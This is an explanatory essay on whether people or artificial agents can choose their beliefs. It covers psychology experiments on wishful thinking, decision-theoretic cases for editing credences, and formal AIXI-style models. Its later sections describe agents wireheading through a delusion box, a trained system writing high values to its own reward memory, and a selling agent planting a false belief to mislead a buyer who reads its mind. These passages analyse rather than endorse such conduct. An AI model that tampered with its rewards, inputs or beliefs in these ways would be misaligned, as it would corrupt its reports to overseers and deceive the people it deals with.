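Turri and colleagues argued that people are too good at working out what others believe to routinely attribute impossible beliefs to them. They concluded that the conceptual version of involuntarism is false and that people probably do sometimes believe at will.

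This conclusion assumes that participants had direct control in mind. Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt (2022), in *Are We Pre-Theoretically Committed to Doxastic Voluntarism?*, replied that surveys cannot settle a dispute about a technical concept that participants may not have. In their own studies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants tended to call a belief chosen even when the person had acquired it by obviously indirect means. Turri and colleagues had tried to address this worry by asking whether a man at a political rally "immediately" believed what the speaker urged, and participants mostly agreed that he did. But a belief pill could also work immediately, and taking one would still be indirect control.

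*People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (Dolan, 2020) describes seven studies by the psychologists Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin, with more than 3,500 participants in total. Participants consistently thought other people had more control over their beliefs than they themselves did, even when the other person was a close friend or held exactly the same belief. They tended to explain their own lack of control by citing the evidence for what they believed. When they judged others, they more often relied on a general idea, such as that anyone can choose to believe anything. The stories about Mrs Platters and Malcolm are about other people, so readers probably credited them with more control than they would have credited to themselves. However, Lombrozo and colleagues found that people think strong evidence, for example that a coin landed heads, restricts what someone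 else can choose to believe.

Asking people whether they can believe at will does not settle whether they can. Rationale Magazine's *Can you choose to believe something, just like that?* describes a survey of more than 300 people who read about possible crimes with ambiguous evidence. Many said they could choose to believe the suspect innocent without gathering more evidence or thinking critically. They may have been right, or they may have been describing acceptance, since anyone can decide to treat a suspect as innocent without believing it.

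None of these surveys gave people a reason to acquire a belief and then checked whether they had acquired it. Cusimano told Dolan that other psychological data suggest people's sense that they have little control over their beliefs is closer to the truth, but that his field has not fully settled the matter.

### Seeing the harmless pattern

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments, with 1,714 participants, that measured beliefs rather than opinions about belief. Wishful thinking here means self-deception that comes from a desire to feel better about the future.

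In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and judged whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. They had set the strength of the shock themselves, at a level they rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. Their answers could not prevent the shock, so they had no practical reason not to answer as accurately as they could. The researchers varied which tilt carried the risk of shock, so a participant's general tendency to see leftward tilts could not explain the results.

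Participants were right about 72.3% of the harmless patterns and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. They also stated how confident they were, which helped determine whether they won a prize. The computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. If a participant's stated confidence was at least that high, she won the prize if her answer was correct. Otherwise, she won it with a probability equal to the number drawn. Overstating or understating her confidence could therefore only reduce her chance of winning. The threat of a shock shifted confidence about as much as it shifted answers, which suggests that participants believed what they reported.

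The researchers ran the next three experiments online and replaced the shock with the loss of money they had given participants at the start.

| Participants | Task | Threat | Gap in accuracy between harmless and threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Judge the tilt of one briefly shown patch | Electric shock | About 4 percentage points |
| 221 | Judge the tilt of one briefly shown patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | About 17 points |
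| 426 | Judge which way a series of eight patches leans overall | Loss of £1 | About 4 points |
| 407 | Judge whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Loss of £1 | About 8.5 points |

Across these four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. An unbiased observer of the same overall skill would have been right about 74% of the time on both, so the threat moved people's answers by about four points in each direction. Guessing would give 50%, so participants' advantage over guessing was almost a third smaller for threatening patterns than for harmless ones. The effect is real but tiny compared with what a Credamite can do. In the shock experiment, participants on average put the probability that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.57%, when the true rate was 50%.

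Engelmann and colleagues also found evidence against two other explanations: that participants thought their answers controlled the outcome, and that fear made them answer carelessly. The gap reappeared when they repeated the shock experiment with 50 new participants. People also differed in their bias in a fairly stable way. In the online experiments, a person's bias in one half of the trials correlated at around 0.5 with their bias in the other half.

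The fifth experiment, with 600 participants, presented the money either as a possible loss or as a possible gain. Wishful thinking appeared again for losses, but people who stood to gain money leaned towards pessimism. This may explain why earlier laboratory studies, nearly all of which used gains, disagreed with one another. It also complicates Kant's prediction of pleasant errors. Some people say they expect the worst in order to avoid disappointment. If this wish shapes beliefs too, a person who could believe at will might sometimes choose a gloomy belief.

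### How wishes get in

In these experiments the wish seems to act while people are perceiving the evidence or drawing a conclusion from it. A wish can also affect how much weight people give to evidence they have understood. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues gave 656 undergraduates an IQ test and then sent them unreliable signals about how they ranked against others. Because the researchers knew exactly how unreliable the signals were, they could compare each student's response with the correct one. Students gave roughly the right weight to their earlier beliefs, but good news changed their beliefs more than bad news did. Engelmann and colleagues note that follow-up studies of this asymmetry have had mixed results, so it is less secure than their own finding about losses.

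Wishes can also affect beliefs through memory. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, found that positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while negative feedback affected them only at first. Participants were also worse at recalling the negative feedback. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective Memory Equilibrium*, point out that participants who had done poorly on an IQ test were more likely to say they could not recall their results, even though that answer never paid the most and they had only three things to remember.

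This resembles what happens in Credam, except that a Credamite forgets that he chose his belief, whereas Zimmermann's participants forgot some of the evidence against theirs. They could then reason sensibly from what they remembered and still reach a flattering conclusion.

*Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023) describes economic research on this kind of selective recall as still young, but there are signs that such recall affects real decisions. Fudenberg and colleagues cite a study that found investors were more likely to remember the positive returns of stocks they had bought, and that this distorted both their beliefs and their later investments. However, remembering good outcomes more readily does not prove that people wanted to hold a favorable belief. They may go over pleasant experiences simply because they enjoy it, and remember them better as a result.

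Having to argue for a claim can also change what people think of it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found that competitive debaters, who argue for whichever side they are given, became persuaded by their own side. The motive is probably different from anxiety, since speakers who believe their own case may find it easier to convince others.

Finally, people can avoid evidence. Engelmann and colleagues cite research on people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, who were optimistic about their chances but reluctant to take the test that would tell them whether they had inherited it. Avoiding evidence is a form of mediated control that requires no skill at self-deception. It is hard to tell from such cases how much of the optimism comes from wishing, because nobody can randomly assign people a reason to be hopeful about their genes.

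### What holds wishes back

All these routes are indirect. In *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?*, Munroe (2025) proposes an explanation for why people have no direct one. The mind uses much of the same machinery to believe something as to imagine it, and to remember an event as to make one up. Nothing marks a thought as a belief or a fantasy, so the mind has to work out where the thought came from. You can imagine playing billiards with David Hume, but no reward would enable you to make the scene seem like a real memory. On this account, the inability to believe at will is one result of a general process that monitors the sources of thoughts.

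Munroe's account fits the experiments well. A person who tries to believe something for money has produced the thought herself, so the monitoring process will normally classify it as imagination. But a belief that comes from a misread pattern or a one-sided memory seems to have a reliable source. The program with the file has no comparable protection if it trusts the mark beside each statement. A programmer could add a process that checks where each mark came from, but an agent with enough access could edit that process too.

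Clear evidence also limits wishful thinking. In the shock experiment, the gap in accuracy was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns but about 2.5 points for the others, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Harder patterns produced more wishful thinking in all four experiments in the table.

Rewards for accuracy did not consistently reduce wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues varied the bonus for a correct answer by a factor of up to 200, from £0.05 to £10. In the first three experiments, people offered the larger bonus took longer and reported concentrating harder, but they became neither more accurate nor less biased. In the dot task, where participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots, the larger bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who responded to it by working harder and becoming more accurate.

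Zimmermann also found that rewards for accuracy reduced the influence of people's motives on their beliefs. But Engelmann and colleagues report that such rewards had no detectable effect on the debaters, and that in another study payments of up to $50 did not eliminate football fans' optimism about their own team. Plausibly, a reward helps when it leads people to collect better evidence or search their memories harder, and does much less when they have already seen all the evidence they will get. If so, people cannot remove a bias at will, just as they cannot adopt a belief at will.

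Strengthening the motive also had surprisingly little effect. When the possible loss rose from £0.10 to £5, participants' average rating of their own anxiety rose from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but wishful thinking rose by only about 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This result fits poorly with economic models in which people choose their beliefs by weighing comfort against the consequences of error.

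Human wishful thinking avoids most of the obstacles to a lasting belief edit, mainly because the changes it makes are small. The resulting states work as beliefs, since participants staked money on their judgements and the investors traded on theirs. Someone who misjudges a tilt never decided to do so, so she has no decision to forget. The mistake also fits easily with her other beliefs, because almost nothing depends on the angle of a striped patch. Later evidence is the hardest obstacle, and selective memory overcomes it only gradually. Zimmermann's participants did take in the bad news before their memory of it faded. None of these processes would make anyone believe something as clearly false as that the United States is a British colony.

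### Would people be less accurate without the limit?

The experiments show that wishes have a modest influence on the beliefs of people who cannot believe at will, but not that this inability is what keeps the influence modest. Testing that directly would require comparing people who can believe at will with people who cannot, and nobody has found a group who can.

The results on ambiguity are the best substitute for direct evidence. People's wishes shift their beliefs more when the evidence is more ambiguous, so it is reasonable to suspect that complete freedom to choose their beliefs would produce even larger shifts. But this extrapolates from shifts of a few percentage points to an unlimited power. It also assumes that people would want to use that power, and the evidence for that is mixed. Larger losses did not clearly increase wishful thinking, and possible gains made people pessimistic.

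A rival explanation of why people are mostly accurate is that mistakes have bad consequences and other people point them out. Someone who wrongly believes that the ice will hold falls through it, and someone who boasts without grounds soon has to answer questions about it. If these pressures account for most of people's accuracy, people would remain fairly accurate even if they could believe at will, because they would seldom find it worthwhile to do so. Bennett's Credamites, too, rarely use their power to believe at will.

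The two explanations are hard to separate in ordinary life. For example, Engelmann and colleagues mention that people may believe in an afterlife for comfort. Everyday evidence does little to settle whether there is one, and being wrong about it does no obvious harm in daily life. Both explanations therefore predict that wishes will have a lot of influence on this belief, the first because the evidence is weak and the second because errors do little harm.

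The laboratory results somewhat favour the first explanation, since clearer patterns reliably reduced wishful thinking and higher stakes usually did not. But a £10 bonus is a much smaller stake than the risk of falling through ice. Outside the laboratory, a person who has suffered from a mistake can also look again, ask someone or take more care next time. The dot task suggests that stakes matter most when people have such options.

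Other people are an even less certain safeguard. They demand reasons, as Hieronymi observed, but they also reward convenient beliefs. The debaters had an audience to persuade, and Mrs Platters had a governor who wanted loyal optimists around him. Whether other people make a person more accurate probably depends on whether they gain from her being right.

To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to compare believers who faced the same evidence, penalties and critics but differed in how much control they had over their own beliefs. Psychologists cannot give a person that control or take it away. An engineer can come closer to this comparison by running an artificial agent on the same tasks with and without permission to edit its memory, but the result might not apply to people.

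## When it pays to choose a false belief

An agent with complete control over its beliefs would still have to decide which ones to have. We can use decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, to work out what it would decide. We treat each belief as an option, ask what would follow if the agent held it, and compare the results. This requires a clear statement of what the agent wants, but no experimental subjects.

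### Choosing beliefs by their consequences

*Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle, 1988) describes a program that would make such comparisons. It would choose changes to its beliefs, preferences and plans as it would choose any other action, by weighing the consequences. Doyle, a computer scientist, thought the AI programs of his day already relied on a crude form of this whenever they used default assumptions. Finding out the facts takes effort and guessing takes almost none, so a guess can be worth making even though it may be wrong. The programs' designers usually weighed the consequences in advance, but Doyle thought a program could also do this itself.

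His first example was Pascal's wager. If God exists, believing brings an infinite reward and doubting brings an infinite loss. If God does not exist, the believer gives up only a few pleasures. Believing therefore has the higher expected value unless the probability of God's existence is exactly zero.

Doyle's second example was his drive to work. Every morning he packed his notebooks into the car and started it without first checking that the car would work. Let *b* be the benefit of the car starting, *c* the effort of packing and starting it, and *C* the much greater effort of checking the engine, electrics and transmission. The outcomes are as follows.

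| | Car works | Car does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Believe that it works | *b* − *c* | −*c* − *C* |
| Doubt that it works | *b* − *C* | −*C* |

If the probability that the car works is *p*, the expected value of believing is *pb* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected value of doubting is *pb* − *C*. The difference between them is *pC* − *c*, so believing is better whenever

*pC* > *c*

The benefit *b* drops out because the driver gets it in either row if the car works. If packing and starting take two minutes and a full check takes an hour, believing is better whenever *p* is above 1/30. (The table contains a small slip, because a doubter whose car passes the check still has to pack and start it. Correcting this changes the condition to *pC* > (1 − *p*)*c* and the threshold to 1/31.)

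Such a low threshold suggests that the table may not be about belief. With these numbers, a driver who gives his car a 10% chance of working should "believe" that it works. In any ordinary sense, he believes that it is broken and that turning the key is an easy way to make sure. The two rows of the table describe two courses of action, trying the car first and checking it first. The driver's credence stays at *p* in both, so he seems to be choosing what to accept rather than what to believe.

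Doyle used "belief" as a technical term whose meaning comes from the role that an item plays in the program, so an assumption that guides planning can count as a belief. But the distinction between accepting and believing still matters for editing. A driver who merely accepts that the car works can redo the calculation if he hears that a breakdown today would strand him in a snowstorm. If he had overwritten *p* with 1, he would have lost the probability he needs to redo it. The program might not even store the assumption as an entry that it could overwrite. Doyle's *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation* (1989) distinguished the beliefs that an agent keeps in memory from those that it reconstructs each time it needs them.

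Doyle warned against two simpler rules for choosing assumptions. A program that assumed whatever was probable enough would waste effort on tautologies, such as "either it is raining or it is not", which are certain but generally worthless. A program that assumed whatever would be useful enough, regardless of probability, would be just as irrational, and Doyle noted that this mistake is called wishful thinking. Pascal's wager comes close to it, because its infinite reward makes belief worthwhile at any probability above zero.

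### The value of free evidence

Doyle's driver skips the check only because it takes effort. If *C* were zero, the condition *pC* > *c* could never hold. In a three-page note in 1967, the British mathematician I. J. Good proved the much more general result that making a free observation before choosing never has a lower expected utility than choosing straight away (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Expected utility is the average of how much an agent values each possible outcome, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

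Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives a numerical example. Horses A and B are equally likely to win tomorrow's race. You can bet on either, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong, or decline to bet. If you choose now, each bet has an expected value of −$0.50, so you should decline and get nothing. But suppose you can first hear an accurate weather forecast, with rain and sunshine equally likely. A has a three-quarters chance of winning in the rain, and B has a three-quarters chance in sunshine. Whatever the forecast, betting on the likelier winner then has an expected value of ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2 = $0.25, so hearing it raises your expected winnings from nothing to 25 cents.

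In general, if *E* stands for the possible results of the observation and *f* for the available acts, Good's theorem states that

Σ Pr(*E*) · max EU(*f* | *E*) ≥ max EU(*f*)

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each possible result, and on the right it picks a single act for all of them. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still take the act it would have taken without looking. The left side is larger if some result would make a different act better.

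Good counted consulting one's own records as an observation, so his theorem applies to an agent's memory as well as to the outside world. Under his assumptions, an agent can't expect to gain by ignoring a note it could read without using any resources, or by deleting it unread.

Those assumptions are stronger than they look. One is that having the information does not affect how good the outcomes are. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first find out who the villain is. She sensibly refuses, because knowing would spoil the novel. If she already knew, she might want to delete the memory, a belief edit that would leave her ignorant rather than mistaken.

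Good also assumed that the agent is certain it will draw the right conclusions from what it learns. In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased. Seeing the first toss would let her make a bet worth 1/3 on average, compared with 0 if she doesn't look. But she thinks she might overreact to it and make a much riskier bet, worth −2 by her current credences. If she puts the probability of overreacting above 1/7, not looking has the higher expected value for her, even if she would in fact have reasoned perfectly. Neth adds that AI agents can malfunction too, so they cannot be certain of their own future reasoning.

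The theorem may also fail when observations are inexact. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of sixty directions. A glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring positions. If the hand is at 53, you are left with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you would pay 60 cents for a ticket that wins $1 if the number is even, and lose. Wherever the hand points, the glance makes the wrong answer about odd or even seem more likely, so you should not look before betting. The example works only if you cannot tell exactly which three positions remain, since otherwise you could infer that the hand is at the middle one. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can be inexact in this way.

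All of these exceptions are reasons to avoid true information. They don't yet give an agent a reason to install a false belief.

### Two ways to judge the same edit

Suppose an agent comes to a bridge and has credence 0.3 that it is safe. Crossing is worth +10 if the bridge is safe and −100 if it is not, and staying put is worth 0. The agent can edit its own credence. It always chooses the act with the higher expected value given its current credence, so it will cross if that credence is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Raising its credence to 0.8 would not change its choice, but raising it to 0.99 would make it cross.

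The value of the edit depends on which credence the agent uses to judge it. By its present credence, crossing is worth

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−100) = −67

By the edited credence, crossing is worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = +8.9

The table also includes the option of inspecting the bridge with a free, perfectly reliable test and crossing only if it is safe.

| Option | Value by the agent's present credence | Average estimate that the agent will have when it acts |
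|---|---|---|
| Leave the credence alone and stay | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect the bridge, then decide | +3 | +3 |
| Edit the credence to 0.99 and cross | −67 | +8.9 |

An agent that judges outcomes by its present credence inspects the bridge if it can, and otherwise stays. It can foresee that the edit would make it confident, but that gives it no reason to choose the edit, because its confidence would not make the bridge safer. An agent that maximises its own later estimate chooses the edit, even over the free inspection. Setting its credence to 1 would raise that estimate further, to +10.

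The agent is not mistaken about the bridge when it chooses the edit. It still gives the bridge a 30% chance of being safe, and it correctly predicts that its estimate will rise to 8.9. It chooses the edit because it wants a high estimate. The false belief comes afterwards, as a means to that goal, which makes this a case of belief-level wireheading.

Doyle distinguished two ways to judge a change in an agent's preferences. One uses the agent's current preferences, and the other accepts only changes that the resulting agent would rank at least as high as the alternatives. Applied to beliefs, the second test does not settle the bridge case, because the agent would stand by either choice afterwards. The edited agent expects crossing to be worth 8.9, the unedited agent expects it to be worth −67, and both expect staying to be worth 0, so each prefers its own position. The outcome therefore depends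 on what the agent's designers made it maximise.

The credence of 0.3 could be wrong, as a defender of the edit might point out, but the edit gives the agent no information about whether it is. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes Good's theorem as the result that a rational agent trusts a better-informed version of itself. An inspection would make the agent at the bridge better informed, while the edit would only make it more confident.

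Ahmed and Salow argue that a rational agent should want its action to depend on the facts, and that observing them is only one way to achieve this. For example, someone betting on a coin could program a computer to choose the bet according to what the coin is made of, without finding out themselves. Similarly, the agent at the bridge could install a device that sets its credence to 0.99 if the bridge is sound and to 0.01 if it is not. The device would change the agent's belief by altering the agent, but by the agent's present credence it would be worth +3, the same as the inspection.

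### When hope is worth something

So far, the agent has cared only about getting across safely. People also enjoy looking forward to things. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Brunnermeier and Parker assume that a person's happiness at any moment depends partly on how good she expects her future to be. An optimistic belief makes her happier now but leads her to make worse decisions. They call a set of beliefs optimal if it gives her the highest average happiness over her whole life, calculated using the true probabilities of what will happen to her.

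Their main result is that a small amount of optimism typically brings a first-order gain (roughly proportional to the size of the bias) and only a second-order loss (roughly proportional to its square). Suppose a farmer can plant any share *x* of her land. A good harvest brings in 1,000*x* and a bad one brings in nothing. Planting costs 500*x*², because the poorer fields take more work. If she believes that the probability of a good harvest is *q*, her best plan is to plant a share *q* of her land. The true probability is 50%.

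| Probability she believes | Profit she looks forward to | Profit she makes on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | 125 |
| 51% | 130.05 | 124.95 |
| 60% | 180 | 120 |
| 70% | 245 | 105 |
| 100% | 500 | 0 |

Moving from 50% to 51% adds 5.05 to the profit she looks forward to and reduces her real profit by 0.05. Moving to 60%, a bias ten times as large, adds 55 and reduces her real profit by 5, a hundred times as much. Planting slightly more than the best plan hardly matters, because the last field planted earns roughly what it costs. The same reasoning applies to many close decisions. If the agent at the bridge had started with a credence of 0.905, it would have lost less than half a point from an edit that tipped it into crossing.

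This argument shows that some optimism beats none, but the best amount need not be small. If the farmer values anticipated profit as much as actual profit, she does best by being certain of a good harvest, even though she then plants everything and earns nothing on average. If she values anticipated profit only a fifth as much, her best belief is that a good harvest has a 62.5% chance. The investors in Brunnermeier and Parker's model never go as far as the farmer who is certain, because having nothing left to spend would be so terrible that they never risk it.

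The investors in the model behave in some recognisable ways. They overestimate the return on whatever they buy, and they like gambles that resemble lottery tickets, which lose money on average but offer a small chance of a large gain. They have to buy a ticket to believe they might win, because nobody in the model can believe in an impossible outcome. In one example, a risky asset does well 75% of the time, but every investor is too optimistic about their own bet. About 78% of them think it does well 82% of the time and buy it, while the others think it does well 38% of the time and bet against it.

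Brunnermeier and Parker think of the process that sets these beliefs as hardwired and subconscious, and the people in their model never learn the true probabilities, so the theory does not describe anyone believing at will. The model reproduces familiar behaviour, but that does not show that people's beliefs arise in this way. The model also implies that higher stakes should make people more accurate, although this mostly did not happen in the experiments on wishful thinking.

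An older model that Brunnermeier and Parker discuss is closer to deliberate choice. In 1982, George Akerlof and William Dickens described workers deciding whether to enter a dangerous industry. The workers know that once there, they will talk themselves out of their fear and may then fail to invest in safety equipment. A worker can therefore account for her future self-deception when she chooses a job, while her beliefs are still accurate.

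An artificial agent gains from hope itself only if its goals give weight to hope. An agent scored only on whether it crosses the bridge gains nothing from looking forward to the other side. But if its score at each step included its own forecast of success, it would gain from optimism as the farmer does, even if it enjoyed nothing.

### Beliefs that affect performance or other people

A belief can also change how well its owner does something. Suppose that the bridge is a sound but narrow rope bridge, and that the danger lies in walking across it nervously. A walker with credence 0.3 in a safe crossing wobbles and has only a 30% chance, while a walker with credence 0.99 stays steady and has a 95% chance. By the agent's present beliefs, the edit is now worth

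0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = +4.5

Even an agent that judges by its present beliefs should make this edit. The new belief is much closer to the truth than in the original case, since the walker's credence in success is 0.99 and her actual chance is 0.95. If a credence of 0.95 would steady her just as well, she could get the same benefit from an accurate belief, as Alice could by settling on a number that the display would then show. A false belief does better than an accurate one only when performing well requires more confidence than the resulting chance of success justifies.

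Optimism may also compensate for another fault. A student who knows that she gives up too easily might do better if she overestimated her talent, because she would then persist for about as long as she should. Brunnermeier and Parker cite economic models in which people whose preferences change over time gain by avoiding information or distorting their beliefs. Like Ann, the student does not trust her later self to act well on the truth. An artificial agent could be in the same position if its designers had made it abandon difficult searches too early. Raising its estimate of success would keep it searching, but correcting its stopping rule would do the same without distorting other decisions that depend on the estimate.

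A false belief can also be useful because of how other people react to it. Hieronymi's poor liar would testify more convincingly if she believed what she said. A machine whose internal states others can read is in a similar position, because it can bluff only if it believes the false claim itself. Suppose a selling agent can get 50 for an item. If it believed that a rival buyer had offered 80, a buyer who inspected its beliefs might pay 80. But the agent would then refuse any lower offer, and would get nothing if the buyer walked away. If the buyer pays 80 with probability *s*, the agent's expected revenue is 80*s*, so the false belief is profitable when 80*s* exceeds 50, which means *s* must be above 0.625.

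This advantage depends on the buyer thinking that the seller's beliefs reflect evidence. Once buyers know that sellers can edit their beliefs, they learn no more from reading a seller's mind than from listening to its sales talk, and *s* falls. Humans may benefit from being unable to simply decide to be convinced, because this means their sincere conviction gives others some information about what they have seen.

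Ignorance can also leave you better off when others have already adapted to it. In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist works out which of two boxes you would choose without any information and puts $1 in it. Someone who saw where the money went offers you a note naming the box, and you think the note is 90% likely to be correct. You will get the dollar if you leave the note unread, but if you read it, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. Schwarz assumes that you judge each choice only by what it would cause. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains that Good's theorem requires that the agent's acts do not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. This condition often fails in games against other players, where extra information can lower a player's expected utility.

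### When accuracy is the best choice

These cases fit a single formula. Let *p* be the agent's present credence and *q* the credence it is considering. Let *a*ₚ and *a*_q be the acts it would choose with each, and let EUₚ be expected utility by its present credence. Finally, let *D* be the value of everything a belief does apart from selecting an act, such as giving pleasure, steadying a walker or persuading a buyer. The edit is then worth

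[EUₚ(*a*_q) − EUₚ(*a*ₚ)] + [*D*(*q*) − *D*(*p*)]

The first bracket can never be positive, because *a*ₚ is by definition the best act by the agent's present credence. At the original bridge it is −67, so hope would have to add more than 67 to justify the edit. If *D* is the same for every credence, the agent can't gain by editing. Brunnermeier and Parker make the same point about their model, where the only reason to distort a belief is that anticipation affects present happiness, and any resulting change in action is a loss.

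Keeping an accurate belief is therefore the best choice if the agent judges edits by its present credence, cares about outcomes rather than its own estimates of them, and its beliefs affect it only through the acts they lead it to choose. It must also be able to trust its later self to choose well, or it may face the student's problem. Accuracy must also be worth the effort. Doyle's driver, for example, was right not to spend an hour inspecting a car that would probably start.

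Under conditions like these, the agent's beliefs need only be accurate. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) states a standard theorem about agents that see only part of their surroundings and act repeatedly. Such an agent can act optimally using only its posterior, the probabilities it assigns after taking all its observations into account. It does not need to remember how it arrived at these probabilities, and replacing them with more encouraging ones could not improve its decisions.

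However, a false belief may sometimes do as well as an accurate one. An agent that will face the bridge once and never think about it again can raise its credence from 0.3 to 0.6 without harm, because it will stay put either way. But its circumstances may change. Suppose the river rises, so that a fall is now worth −10 instead of −100. Crossing then looks worthwhile at any credence above 0.5. The edited agent will cross, although crossing is worth −4 at its original credence of 0.3. An agent that does not know what decisions it will face has a reason to avoid even edits that seem harmless.

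By the same argument, an agent has a reason to keep whatever credence it already has, accurate or not. Once the agent at the original bridge has edited its credence to 0.99, it will refuse to change it back to 0.3, because it now expects that doing so would lose it a gain of 8.9. But it should still welcome a free inspection, since it values crossing straight away at 8.9 and inspecting first at 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. Unless the edit also changed how it treats evidence, the agent therefore has a reason to carry out a test that would most likely show it was wrong.

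## Formal models of agents that can alter their inputs or themselves

Researchers have modelled agents that act indefinitely, start out knowing almost nothing about their surroundings, and discover that they can tamper with their own senses or code. Most of this work builds on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its environment and gives shorter programs a higher initial probability. It discards programs that conflict with its observations and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to work out what an extremely capable agent would do.

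AIXI stands outside the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but has no reason to think the game could change him. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world, so the world can change it.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), removed part of that protection. They placed a "delusion box" between an AIXI-like agent and its environment, so every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run, which can replace the observation with anything the agent likes. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box after learning that it probably exists.

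The reward-seeker receives a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation and maximises the total. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 every time. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau made assumptions that favour honest work. If there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing, while honest work earns a perfect 1. The average reward per step is then

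- with the box, at least P(DB) × 1
- without the box, at most P(DB) × *r* + (1 − P(DB)) × 1

The first exceeds the second when 2P(DB) − P(DB) × *r* > 1, which means

P(DB) > 1/(2 − *r*)

An agent that averages 0.5 honestly will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. An agent that averages 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. Exploration can bring the agent arbitrarily close to certainty, so even one with a very high honest average eventually passes the threshold. It may switch earlier, since the assumptions strongly favored honesty.

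*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to systems that people train with rewards. A simple system may just associate high reward with doing what people want. A system that understands its own training could notice that each past success also put a high number in a certain memory location, and it could write a high number there itself. This argument assumes that training makes a system pursue reward itself, rather than the things that earned reward.

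The goal-seeker gets a utility of 1, only once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose that reaching the goal takes ten steps but faking the same evidence with the box takes three. The box is then worth using once its probability exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128.

### Agents that value accuracy

The other two agents seem to care only about getting the world right, yet they treat the box in opposite ways.

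The prediction-seeker scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It will miss many points in a complicated environment, because the number of mistakes it makes before settling on the right program is roughly −log of that program's initial probability. It makes fewer mistakes finding out that there is a box than finding out exactly which environment lies behind it. Once the agent thinks a box is more likely than not, it programs the box to produce something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. From then on it predicts every observation correctly and learns nothing more about its surroundings.

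*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a similar difficulty, the "dark room problem", for agents that try to minimise surprise. Such an agent would stay in a dark room, where it can predict everything it sees, even if other places would be better for its survival. FEPS avoids this with an exploratory phase, in which changing one parameter makes the agent prefer actions it expects to improve its model.

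The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can by some distant date. The box returns only what the agent set it to return, so its output can't rule out any candidate for the environment behind it. Ring and Orseau argued that an ideal knowledge-seeker, which already knows how its actions will turn out, would not keep using the box, and they expected a learning one to behave similarly. They concluded that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence.

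But some definitions of knowledge-seeking have a weakness of their own. Ring and Orseau's agent seeks observations that it finds hard to predict. This works in their model because the environments are deterministic programs, so every surprise rules out some of them. In a world with real randomness, the agent may learn nothing from a surprise. *AIXIjs* (2017) shows this in a simulated grid where one tile, next to the agent's starting position, emits random noise. Two agents that sought unpredictable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise incessantly. A third, which sought observations that would change its probabilities for the possible environments, ignored the noise and explored normally. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives the theoretical reason, that noise distracts agents seeking unpredictability from telling environments apart.

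An agent can therefore value accuracy in a way that fails to make its beliefs more accurate. If it scores itself by the number of correct predictions, it gains by making its questions easy, and if it counts surprises, it gains by watching random noise. Counting changes in its own probabilities works better, but only while evidence alone causes those changes. An agent that could edit its probabilities directly, and that scored every change as a discovery, could raise its score by switching back and forth between certainty that a claim is true and certainty that it is false.

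### What the box leaves alone

Despite its name, the delusion box need not give the agent a false belief, because the agent has a record of what it told the box to do, like the robot that remembers covering its own lens. The reward-seeker can fake the reward and let the rest of each observation through. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user, but note that, unlike a human, it can still reason and receive information from the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world.

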